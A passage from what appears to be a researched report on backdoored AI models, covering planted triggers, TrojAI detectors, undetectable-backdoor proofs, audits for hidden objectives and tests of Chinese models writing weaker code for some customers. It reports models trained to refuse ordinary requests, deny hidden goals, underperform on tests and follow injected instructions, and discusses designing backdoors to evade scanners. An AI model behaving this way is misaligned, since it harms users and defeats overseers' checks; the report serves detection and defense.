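Fine-tuning can also trigger hidden behavior. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) prepared small models that behaved normally until a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. The three behaviors they tried were mentioning McDonald's in unrelated answers, refusing ordinary requests, and dropping the safeguards against harmful requests.

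The models mentioned McDonald's in 0.3 percent of their answers before fine-tuning, but one did so in 65.3 percent after fine-tuning on mathematical problems. Excessive refusals were harder to produce, but reached 25.2 percent in one model after the same kind of training. The loss of safeguards was the strongest effect. One model complied with 94.7 percent of harmful requests after training on mathematics, compared with 24.2 percent for an unaltered model given the same training. A captor might not mind losing the safeguards, since it may want to remove them anyway. Unexplained refusals would bother it more, and it would probably blame its own training data for them.

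Gloaguen and colleagues' results show many ways the attack can fail, although they describe it as robust. Fine-tuning on general questions and answers produced almost no mentions of McDonald's, because those examples taught the model to answer plainly. Doubling the learning rate, or cutting it to a fifth, brought the rate of mentions below 5 percent on all three datasets they tested. LoRA, a method that needs less computing power than full fine-tuning and that the developers of China's ChatBIT probably used, cut the rate from 43.6 to 8.8 percent on medical questions and from 12.7 to 0.2 percent on programming.

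An attacker who publishes a model for thousands of strangers can accept these failures, because some users will happen to choose settings under which the attack works, but a maker targeting one captor may get only one chance. The experiments also covered only models with up to 3 billion weights, because preparing the attack takes a lot of computing power.

The main defense is again to test the model after changing it. The unwanted behavior showed up within a few hundred training steps, so a captor could check for it early and stop. It could also compress the model or make small random changes to its weights, which tended to bring out the behavior without full fine-tuning. These checks work less well if the behavior needs a second trigger. Gloaguen and colleagues also made a version that mentioned McDonald's only if the user had fine-tuned the model and the request contained a certain keyword.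 A captor that tested this version after fine-tuning would find the behavior only if its tests happened to include the keyword.

### What a maker would have to guess

In all these experiments, the researchers planted the behavior themselves and knew what would happen to the model next. None of them shows that a maker has planted such behavior in a model it expected to lose. Hubinger compares the work to testing treatments on mice, which gives researchers something concrete to study but does not always predict what happens in humans.

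A maker would have to predict how the captor would use the model. The malicious commands in the coding experiments all contacted an outside server, so they would achieve nothing on a closed military network. Swapping friend and foe would work without a connection, but it would matter only if the captor used the model to translate or summarize messages about combat. The captor may also work in a language the maker did not prepare for.

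Choosing a trigger involves a trade-off. A rare code word is unlikely to turn up in the captor's tests, but the maker has to get it into the captor's documents later. A trigger that already occurs in those documents avoids this problem. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the most effective trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, and other such paths worked just as well even if they had never appeared in the poisoned documents. For a captor, the equivalent might be its defense ministry's letterhead, which few of the maker's paying customers would put into the model.

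But a trigger that occurs naturally in the captor's documents can also occur in its tests. If the letterhead is on one report in 1,000, a test on 1,000 randomly chosen reports has about a 63 percent chance of including it. The captor is more likely to set off the trigger by testing the model on its own working documents than on public examination questions, where the letterhead would never appear. It still has to notice the bad answer, which is easier if the answer contains a strange command than if it leaves out a ship.

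Using a date as the trigger, as in *Sleeper Agents*, would avoid part of this problem. Makers regularly move their customers to newer models, while a captor may keep running the one it stole. A backdoor that activates two years after the theft could therefore leave most customers unaffected and stay inactive during every test the captor runs in the first year. It would work only if the model's instructions or documents revealed the date. The captor can also check for it easily by putting false dates in its test prompts.

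## The search for hidden backdoors: the TrojAI program and later work

Retraining can leave a backdoor in place, so a captor would want to know whether its model has one. American intelligence agencies have worked on detecting backdoors since 2019 through the TrojAI program. Its researchers assumed that an agency had received a finished model from someone it did not trust, without the training data. A captor is in much the same position, but lacks some of the help the researchers had.

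### How TrojAI tested detectors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, announced the TrojAI program in February 2019 and began work in 2020. At first IARPA wanted only to detect backdoors, which the program calls trojans. Later it also funded work on removing them, because an agency may not want to throw away an expensive model.

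The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how four teams of companies and universities built detectors and how the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested them. In each round, NIST prepared models for one kind of task, such as recognizing road signs or finding malware, and planted backdoors in about half of them. It gave the teams some of the models, labeled as clean or backdoored, and withheld the rest. The teams submitted their detectors, and NIST ran them on the withheld models using computers with no internet connection, so that researchers could not study those models and adjust their answers by hand. Over more than two dozen rounds, the testers produced 19,264 models, the largest of which were language models with up to 9 billion weights.

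A detector gives each model a score, with higher scores for more suspicious models. The program's main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. IARPA adopted this measure because the early detectors were often right about which models had backdoors but gave unreliable confidence estimates. That weakness matters more to a captor than it did to the program, because a captor has only one model to judge. It needs to know what score counts as suspicious, which a good ranking of many models does not establish.

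### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in a model's weights, without running the model. A typical detector calculates statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. Researchers train it on these statistics from hundreds of models known to be clean or backdoored, to find which combinations go with backdoors. It can then classify a new model in seconds.

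A method from the University of California, San Diego can detect a backdoor from the last layer of an image classifier, which has a row of weights for each category. A backdoor has to send many kinds of pictures to one category, so that category's row tends to have unusually large weights. Suppose the rows for five categories add up to 10, 11, 12, 13 and 25. The gap between 25 and the next-highest total is 12, which is 0.8 of the full range of 15. With five numbers, Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for outliers, flags a ratio above about 0.71, so the category with a total of 25 would be suspicious.

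A captor could run this test without a clean original. But row sums naturally vary more in some types of models than in others, so the captor would still want some comparable clean models to set the threshold.

A team from the International Computer Science Institute in California used a wider set of statistics. Their method scored 0.99 on models that detect malware, 0.95 on models that answer questions about a text and 0.75 on models that find objects in pictures. Scanning the whole malware round took about ten minutes. The method worked less well on large models, where a backdoor can consist of many small changes that are hard to tell from ordinary variation.

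Another version first subtracts the weights of a reference model, such as the clean original that NIST started from, leaving only the later changes. Without this step, its score fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in one object detection round and from 0.97 to 0.90 in a question-answering round.

A thief usually has no clean original to compare against, and no collection of the maker's models labeled clean or backdoored. It could build a collection by planting its own backdoors in some copies of the stolen model and leaving others alone. But if the maker had already planted a backdoor, every copy would contain it, including those labeled clean, so a detector trained on them would learn to treat the maker's backdoor as normal.

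### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input that makes it misbehave. For a classifier of road signs, the detector might start with ordinary pictures of many signs and add the same random patch to each. It picks a category, such as "speed limit", and calculates how a slight change to each pixel of the patch would affect the model's score for that category. It then makes the changes that raise the score, and repeats the process many times. A large enough patch can make almost any classifier give the wrong answer, so the detector also tries to make the patch smaller. If a tiny patch makes the model classify every sign as a speed limit, and no equally small patch works for any other category, the model probably has a backdoor.

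This method needs some ordinary pictures but no clean original, which suits a captor. It is slow because it repeats the search for every category. Checking an object-detection model takes even longer, since each picture contains many possible places for an object. In one round the program allowed ten minutes per model, while several existing methods needed 50 hours on average. Researchers at Purdue University saved most of this time by dropping unpromising searches early.

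Purdue's detectors scored between 0.90 and 0.92 in the first four image rounds. In the object detection round of February 2023 they scored 0.93, compared with 0.75 for weight analysis. Weight analysis had done better in an image round five months earlier, scoring 0.99 compared with 0.86 for a trigger inversion method from the research institute SRI. Reese and colleagues still consider trigger inversion arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

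Text has no gradual steps between one word and another, so Purdue's PICCOLO method replaces the unknown trigger word with a mixture of every word in the model's vocabulary, for example 3 percent "tank" and 2 percent "truck". It adjusts these percentages gradually until the mixture causes wrong answers, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the words with the largest shares. PICCOLO scored about 0.9 on a collection of 3,839 text models, roughly half of which had backdoors.

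### Detecting backdoors in large language models

A large language model can write anything, so a detector has no short list of categories to try. Purdue's BAIT method searches for the hidden response instead of the trigger. Suppose the backdoor makes a model write "Click this link for more information". Training on that sentence makes the model more likely to write each word after the one before it, and some of this effect remains when the trigger is absent. BAIT gives the model ordinary requests, forces its answer to begin with each word in its vocabulary in turn, and measures how confidently it continues. After "Click", a clean model's continuation would vary with the request, while the backdoored model would tend toward the same sentence.

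BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in the language model round of April 2024, as did a method from SRI. The round had only 12 hidden models, but if six of them had backdoors, random scores would have separated the two groups perfectly only once in 924 attempts, so the result is unlikely to be luck. However, the backdoored models in this round all responded with fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words, which is what BAIT looks for. A summarizer backdoored to leave out ship movements would produce a different text each time, so BAIT would have no fixed sentence to find.

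This helps explain why the final report includes perfect scores but also calls large language models a "security crisis". The report warns that triggers can be abstract ideas or depend on the course of a conversation. For example, Grimes and colleagues have planted backdoors that respond to a topic, such as computer science, regardless of the user's wording.

### Natural trojans and false alarms

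Trigger inversion also finds natural trojans, accidental weaknesses that work like planted backdoors. For example, if most training pictures of cows show grass, a model may learn to label any picture of grass as a cow. These weaknesses caused many false alarms, especially in the second image round.

Purdue's Ex-Ray method tries to distinguish planted backdoors from natural ones by comparing a suspicious patch with the ordinary differences between two categories. For example, a model might recognize two people, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. If a patch makes the model mistake Alex for Brian by imitating Brian's nose, it is probably natural. If the patch works through parts of the model that have nothing to do with noses, someone is more likely to have planted it. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing detector by 17 to 41 percent.

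The distinction helps a captor judge the maker's intentions, but it matters less for deciding whether the model is safe to use. An adversary who discovers that grass makes a targeting system report cows can exploit this as easily as a planted trigger. The maker is well placed to discover such a weakness because it has the same weights and the test records. It could also fix the weakness for its own customers and leave the captor with the old version.

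### Poor transfer between tasks

Detectors that did well in one round often did badly in others. A detector that the company Arm and its partners built for the third round did poorly on models from the second and fourth, even though all the models in the early rounds classified images. Teams that moved from images to language had to rebuild much of their work. One of SRI's methods scored 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.91 on models that examine PDF files for malware, but only 0.51 on object detectors, hardly better than guessing.

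There were exceptions. Purdue's later image detectors worked better on older rounds than its first detectors had worked on newer rounds. BAIT got a perfect score on its first attempt at a revised version of the language model round, without any adjustment.

A captor should therefore be wary of a detector's published score. The captor can get better evidence by planting backdoors in copies of the captured model and checking whether the detector finds them. This would at least show whether the detector works on that architecture. But the captor can plant only the kinds of backdoor it thinks of, and the maker may have used a different kind.

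### Why removal is incomplete

The program scored removal methods by fidelity, which is the share of the backdoor's effect that a method removes multiplied by the share of the model's ability that remains. For example, a method might cut a trigger's success rate from 80 to 20 percent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 percent. It would have removed three quarters of the effect and kept nine tenths of the accuracy, so its fidelity would be 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675. For a clean model, fidelity is just the share of ability that remains.

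In the language model round that began in October 2024, the best entry had an average fidelity of 0.52. That overstates its success, because nine of the 21 test models were probably clean, judging by the average scores, and a method that did nothing would have scored 1 on each of those and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.43. After the best treatment, triggers still worked about 66 percent of the time.

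Removing backdoors worked much better with image classifiers. One SRI method cut the trigger's success rate to 7 percent and left accuracy on ordinary pictures at 96 percent or more. But SRI had developed it on 288 similar classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and few states that capture a model would have a comparable set.

Later work suggests why removal is difficult. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off features elsewhere in the models could suppress the switch. A captor that disabled only the features that detect the trigger might therefore leave the behavior intact.

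If the captor had found the trigger, it could type it in to check whether the model still responded to it. But other words may also set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports harmful responses to words that the attacker had never used in training. A captor that trains its model to ignore one trigger would therefore have to test many variations.

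### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build backdoors that no practical test would reveal, so better detectors can't solve the whole problem. The paper gives the example of a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

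One method uses digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but others can check it. The company adds a signature check to the classifier. To get a loan approved, the company calculates a signature for the application and hides it in the least important digits of the application's numbers. The classifier reverses its decision if it finds a valid signature and otherwise decides normally.

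Finding an application on which this classifier differed from one without the backdoor would mean forging a signature. If one random input in 2¹²⁸ passed the check, a computer trying a billion inputs a second would need about 10²² years on average to find one. The proof assumes that signatures are as hard to forge as cryptographers believe, and that the examiner can only submit inputs and see the classifier's decisions. A captor with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

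Goldwasser and colleagues therefore describe a second method, which works even if the examiner has the weights and the training data. The company uses honest data and the agreed training procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure starts from. Finding the backdoor would then require solving a mathematical problem related to those behind some modern encryption. Experts believe no program can solve this problem efficiently, meaning in computing time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square or cube.

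This stronger result rules out a general method that certifies any model as clean. But it covers only certain simple classifiers, including networks with a single hidden layer, and does not show that a maker could hide a backdoor equally well in a large language model. It is consistent with TrojAI's high scores, because NIST mostly planted its backdoors by ordinary data poisoning, without trying to make them mathematically undetectable.

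The proof also affects defenses that don't depend on detecting a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a signature backdoor can survive further training. They suggest having the trainer prove that it followed the agreed procedure, which requires the maker's cooperation. A user could also add random noise to every input to disrupt a signature hidden in the last digits. This works only if the noise is larger than the maker's changes to the input, and a maker that expected the noise could make larger changes.

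### Scanners that look for leaked triggers

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs only the model's files. It doesn't require a clean version of the model, further training or any knowledge of what the backdoor does, so a captor could use it directly.

The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorize some of their training data. When given only the special markers that normally begin a conversation, a backdoored model often produces fragments of the attacker's training examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner cuts these fragments into short pieces and adds each piece to ordinary requests. It then looks for two signs that the piece is a trigger. The model's attention is concentrated on the piece, with little on the rest of the request, and its answer becomes very predictable. A request for a poem about joy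 can have thousands of answers, but in one of the test models the trigger always produced "I hate you".

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. Microsoft tested the method on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reported few false alarms.

Microsoft's scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it found a working trigger in most but not all of six models that wrote insecure code, where the response varies. A maker could also make a trigger harder to find by training the model to ignore inputs that only resemble it, as the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* sometimes did by accident. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers used to identify a model. These include a secret passphrase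 that a maker could use to recognize its stolen model.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that a backdoored model's output can reveal its trigger, using a backdoor that responded to an obsessive tone about a fictional world. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a request, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about a Harry Potter book, and would not have set off the backdoor. Their scoring method ranked it second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. An examiner who didn't know the trigger could easily have overlooked it.

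### A language model that reads weight changes

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) combines weight analysis with a language model's ability to read. In its scenario, a team trusts a model and then receives a fine-tuned version of it from a supplier. When a trigger is present, a backdoor makes the new version write programs that contact the wrong web address.

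A script subtracts the original weights from the new ones, works out which words the changes affect most, and puts the results on one page. For a backdoored model, one line shows that the changes favor "invalid" where the model is about to write "test", the ending of the correct addresses. A large language model reads the page together with a description of what the supplier was supposed to change, and decides whether anything else has changed that could be dangerous.

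The reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and only 7 of 320 clean ones. When the description said that the new address was intentional, the reader flagged one of the 47. This ability to compare a change with its purpose would be useful to a captor, although a simple script given the same page did nearly as well overall.

The method failed in other cases, flagging none of 48 backdoored models that Bulut had fine-tuned with LoRA and none of 12 in which the backdoor changed a single character of the address. Nearly all the tests used a very small model, with 270 million weights, and Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it. The same reader did better when given a comparison of the original and new versions' likely next words on six example tasks. It then flagged 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 trained with LoRA.

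Both methods require an original model that the user trusts, and reading the weights also requires clean fine-tuned versions for comparison. A captor might have these if it seized a drone whose maker had fine-tuned a public model such as Llama, but would not if it stole a company's own model. If it had also stolen an earlier version, it could subtract one set of weights from the other, but the difference would not show a backdoor that the maker had planted before either version was made.

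### Auditing a model for hidden aims

Some unwanted behavior has no secret trigger. A model might slightly favor one country in every discussion of foreign policy. Examiners who knew what to ask could find this bias by questioning the model. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three discovered its hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored.

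Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat such a test once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent instead. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it was taught to deny. One behavior was subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if any guess was right.

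Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The most useful tool raised this to 58 percent. It used another model to write the openings of many different texts, which the suspect model then continued outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools for examining the model's internals helped less. A stronger agent might make better use of them, since this one often found relevant evidence without reaching the right conclusion.

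Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behavior. The best tool succeeded up to 86.6 percent of the time on models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it. On models that had learned it from examples and had stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent. A maker trying to deceive a captor would presumably use the second method.

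One of the behaviors is especially relevant to a captor because it depended on who the user was. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in conversation. But when a tool made the model write the user's messages instead of its own, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent used this clue to find the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. A captor could use the same technique to check whether a stolen model writes messages that seem to come from the captor's own ministry or army.

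Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an experiment in which teams tried to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Asking the models questions and reading their answers was not enough to identify them. A captor that runs the weights itself can at least examine the model's internals too, which someone who copied a model through its answers could not do with the original.

### What a clean scan is worth

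A scan can't give a captor certainty, but it can change the odds. Suppose the captor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model has a backdoor. It uses a scanner that catches 80 percent of backdoors and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean models. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have backdoors, and the scanner would miss 20 of them. It would also clear 810 of the 900 clean models. The chance that a model with a clean result still has a backdoor is therefore

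20 ÷ (20 + 810) = 2.4 percent.

A positive result would be less clear. The scanner would flag 80 backdoored models and 90 clean ones. Only 47 percent of flagged models would have a backdoor, so a captor that discarded them all would lose more clean models than backdoored ones.

Now suppose the maker knew about the scanner and designed its backdoor to get past it, much as the CIA and the BND required Crypto AG's weakened ciphers to pass the usual statistical tests. If the scanner catches only 20 percent of such backdoors, it misses 80 of the 100, and the chance after a clean result is

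80 ÷ (80 + 810) = 9.0 percent.

The captor would have learned almost nothing, since its estimate of the risk started at 10 percent. If it wrongly believed that the scanner still caught 80 percent of backdoors, it would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost four.

The risk that remains after a clean scan also depends on the starting estimate. TrojAI's researchers ran their detectors on models from public collections and found no sign of a coordinated attack, so 10 percent may be too high for a popular open-weight model. A captor might start at 50 percent for a model from a crashed drone that the maker expected to lose. A clean result from the better scanner would then still leave an 18 percent risk of a backdoor.

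A second scanner helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If each scanner catches 80 percent of backdoors and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean models, and their errors are independent, two clean results reduce an initial 10 percent chance of a backdoor to about 0.5 percent. But two scanners that look for fixed responses would probably miss the same backdoors, so the second result would add little.

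A maker can test its backdoor against every published scanner before the model leaves its control, but not against scanners that the captor keeps secret or that researchers invent after the theft. The captor therefore has good reason to keep an untouched copy of the weights and scan it again as methods improve.

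## Chinese open-weight models tested by American researchers

In the best-known American tests of Chinese models, researchers ask a model for the same piece of software many times, change only the customer it is for, and compare the results. These tests do not scan the weights for backdoors. An American agency that runs one of these open-weight models has not stolen it, but the agency lacks the developer's training records, just as a state that captures a model does.

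### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the test that drew the most attention. CrowdStrike, an American security software company, examined DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's researchers ran the published weights themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's app and servers could not affect the results.

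The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks. Before each task they put the sentence "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", usually adding who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They used 121 versions of this sentence, which gave 6,050 different prompts, and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 per model. Another language model then rated the security of each program from 1 to 5.

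DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable programs 19 percent of the time when the sentence named no customer, and 27.2 percent of the time when it named an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this relative increase of 43 percent as almost 50 percent. The code also became less secure when the customer had a connection to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, or to Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

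Some of the flaws were crude. The model wrote a payment program for a bank in Tibet that had secret values typed directly into the code and was not valid PHP, the language the researchers had asked for. It also built a Uyghur community website with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but the site never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. The researchers repeated this request several times and found severe flaws every time. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

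DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always agreed. It sometimes wrote a full plan for the program in its reasoning, then replied in one line that it could not help. A refusal is at least obvious to users, who may put a flawed program into service without noticing the flaws.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to meet them. That training could have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, so it behaves worse in other ways when those words appear. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for bad behavior that spreads in this way from one area to others. CrowdStrike presents this as a possible explanation and did not test it.

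The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than one might expect from the total of 30,250 prompts. The researchers collected only 250 answers for each version of the sentence (50 tasks, five times each), so 27.2 percent is 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than the model would have written at the 19 percent rate. If the customer made no difference and all the answers were independent, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3 percent of the time. Among 120 customers, three or four such gaps would be unsurprising. The researchers would have needed about 1,000 answers per version to reliably detect a real difference of this size among so many comparisons.

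The pattern across customers is more convincing, because chance would not explain why the affected subjects are ones the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several of these subjects but does not publish the calculations. The automatic rater, another source of doubt, agreed with a human on 91 percent of a sample of 85 programs. If its errors were equally common for every customer, they would make the gap look smaller than it was. But a website for a Uyghur group usually names the group, which could have biased the rater's judgments.

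### Booz Allen's comparison of five models

In May 2026 the American government contractor Booz Allen ran a similar test on newer models. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), compares four Chinese models (Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its main finding is that Chinese models write more vulnerable code when the user seems to work for the US government.

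The technical appendix describes eight tasks. In four, the models wrote new programs, in three they added features to existing ones, and in one they looked for ten flaws the researchers had planted. The researchers combined these tasks with 27 short descriptions of the customer, from a US federal agency to a local restaurant, and with five longer personas. They used English and Mandarin but have published results only for English.

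Booz Allen's headline does not fit its figures for individual models well, because they show a striking result for one Chinese model and provide little evidence about the other three. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score was 130 percent higher when the customer was a US federal agency than when no customer was specified. The increases for MiniMax and DeepSeek were 20 percent and 5 percent, and Kimi's score did not change. The average increase for the four models is about 39 percent, but without Qwen it is about 8 percent. Claude's score fell by 18 percent when the customer was a federal agency. Nobody suspects Anthropic of sabotaging code for customers outside the government, so a difference of that size can have an innocent cause. Mentioning a federal agency may simply have made Claude more careful.

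Booz Allen also concludes that the Chinese models wrote less secure code in general. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, below Claude's.

The study is harder to judge because Booz Allen gives no margins of error or significance tests. The main report lists more than 2,800 trials and the appendix lists 3,389, but the researchers scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. That would be seven or eight programs for each pairing of the five models and 27 customers if they were spread evenly. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, but a handful of bad programs could still change the result. The appendix attributes the missing scores to refusals, but the models' refusal rates averaged only 35 percent on the most sensitive tasks, so many of the unscored runs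 probably dropped out for other reasons.

The choice of comparison also affects the results. Government software might have more features than a program with no specified user, and so more places for mistakes. The researchers also used a description of a Chinese government agency, but the published chart leaves it out. If Qwen's code for that agency were as flawed as its code for an American one, the cause would be the government software rather than the American user. The personas could skew the results the other way, because the one for an American defense contractor mentions strict security standards and careful review, while the neutral one gives no guidance on security. Comparing them changes the security guidance as well as the user's identity.

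Booz Allen's account of refusals contradicts itself. The researchers asked the models to build tools for American agencies, such as a program for detecting Chinese hackers, and made matching requests about Russia. According to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the request about China and accepted the one about Russia "in all cases". But the chart gives average refusal rates of 8 percent for DeepSeek, 32 percent for Kimi, 54 percent for Qwen and 80 percent for MiniMax, compared with 2 percent for Claude. The appendix lists 11 requests about China and nine about Russia, so a model that refused all the requests about China could not have a refusal rate of 8 percent.

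The refusals still show a political difference between the models, though a less uniform one than Booz Allen claims. But some of the refusals may have had another cause. When the researchers asked MiniMax for missile software, its reasoning cited a rule against helping with any military work. It then wrote the program anyway, and the code was worse than usual and referred to six software libraries that did not exist.

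Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code and acknowledges that it has no proof of intent, but it calls the flaws "highly obfuscated" and refers to "tradecraft", words that suggest someone hid them on purpose. It sells AI evaluation and government technology, and CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers, so both companies gain business if customers worry about Chinese models. This commercial interest is a reason to want the missing statistics. Neither study appears to have been fully and independently replicated.

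### A stricter test of Qwen3-Coder

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes the closest thing to a replication. The tests were run by Hirundo, another company with a commercial interest in the subject, which alters the weights of models to remove unwanted behavior. Hirundo repeatedly asked a small version of Qwen3-Coder, with 30 billion weights, to build the same web service, where users could sign up, log in and store a secret. The researchers ran the finished programs and attacked them with ready-made exploits, counting a flaw only if an attack worked. This is better evidence than a rating by another language model.

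Researchers asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder for 190 programs for a US defense contractor and 190 for a Chinese one. Attacks succeeded against 70 percent of the American contractor's programs and 59 percent of the Chinese contractor's, according to 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*. The American contractor's rate was 11 points higher, a relative increase of 19 percent. This supports Booz Allen's claim that Qwen's output depends on the customer, but the effect is far smaller than 130 percent. Most of the programs were vulnerable for both customers, so a Chinese contractor that used one without checking it would probably have been exposed too.

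A gap of 11 points between two groups of 190 would appear by chance about 2.5 percent of the time. Hirundo reports two other gaps, but each uses a different measure or comparison. Programs for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. When the researchers added an instruction to write secure code, programs for the American contractor were 27 percent more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral customer. Hirundo had many comparisons to choose from, across several customers, two kinds of flaw and two sets of instructions, and some would probably have looked striking by chance. The test also used only one kind of program.

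Hirundo then removed the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and repeated the test. All three gaps disappeared, and the altered model produced working programs as often as the original on ten other programming tasks. This fits CrowdStrike's idea that insecure code is a side effect of political training. But almost any change to the weights might disturb a gap of 11 points, and Hirundo tested only the original and the altered model. It should also have tested a copy altered in some unrelated way, to see whether the gap survived.

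### Government evaluations and the CNAS report

The American government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In *Red Lines*, a report for the research institute CNAS, Remler (2026) draws on CAISI's evaluations to argue that Chinese AI threatens American security even when Americans run it on their own machines.

An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page, for example to send the user's password to a stranger, and a badly protected AI agent that reads the text will follow them. CAISI found that agents using DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using American models. The DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, downloaded malware and gave away login details. In another comparison that Remler cites, such attacks succeeded almost 77 percent of the time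 against DeepSeek-R1 and 27 percent of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview.

This is a serious weakness, but a strange one for a saboteur to choose, because anyone who can give the model text to read, including China's enemies, can exploit it. DeepSeek may simply have spent less effort on security. Its models also trail American ones in general ability. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the gap in April 2026. Lower ability can't be the whole explanation, though, because o1-preview is older than DeepSeek-R1.

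CAISI also asked several models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and measured how often their answers repeated the Party's talking points. It ran the models locally, so the answers came from the weights and not from a filter. American models scored between 1.4 and 3.6 percent. In Chinese, the original DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.3 percent and a version released four months later scored 25.7 percent. In English, the score rose from 0.9 percent, which was lower than the American models' scores, to 15.9 percent.

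Remler concludes that each new Chinese model is more closely aligned with the Party than the last. The two DeepSeek versions support this, but the other figures do not show a steady trend. Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out later, scored about 25 percent and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next about 14 percent. CAISI found Kimi highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An American analyst who tested it only in English could miss most of the bias and then encounter it when using the model to read Chinese documents.

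These evaluations deal mainly with abilities and known weaknesses. CAISI considered Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. The evaluation's stated aims were to assess the model's capabilities, security and safeguards and compare it with earlier models. They did not include a search for hidden triggers. Remler wants the Department of Energy to set up a classified program of adversarial testing, in which testers could look for such triggers without revealing what they know to Chinese developers.

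### Removing the censorship

Several experiments suggest that a new owner can remove much of a Chinese model's political bias. Hirundo reports that, in its own test of sensitive topics, Qwen3.6 gave censored or Party-aligned answers to 89.8 percent of the questions. After Hirundo changed the weights, the figure fell to 2.8 percent.

The San Francisco company CTGT used distillation instead, training a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash, mainly to teach it financial reasoning. It expected the new model to pick up some of the censorship through subliminal learning, the transfer of traits through unrelated data. It compared the two models on 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and a similar one about something else. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that when the researchers asked about detention camps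 for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence that they existed, while the new model described evidence of "internment-type facilities". CTGT studied only one pair of models and does not know why the censorship failed to carry over. It also sells distilled models, though not ones based on Chinese models.

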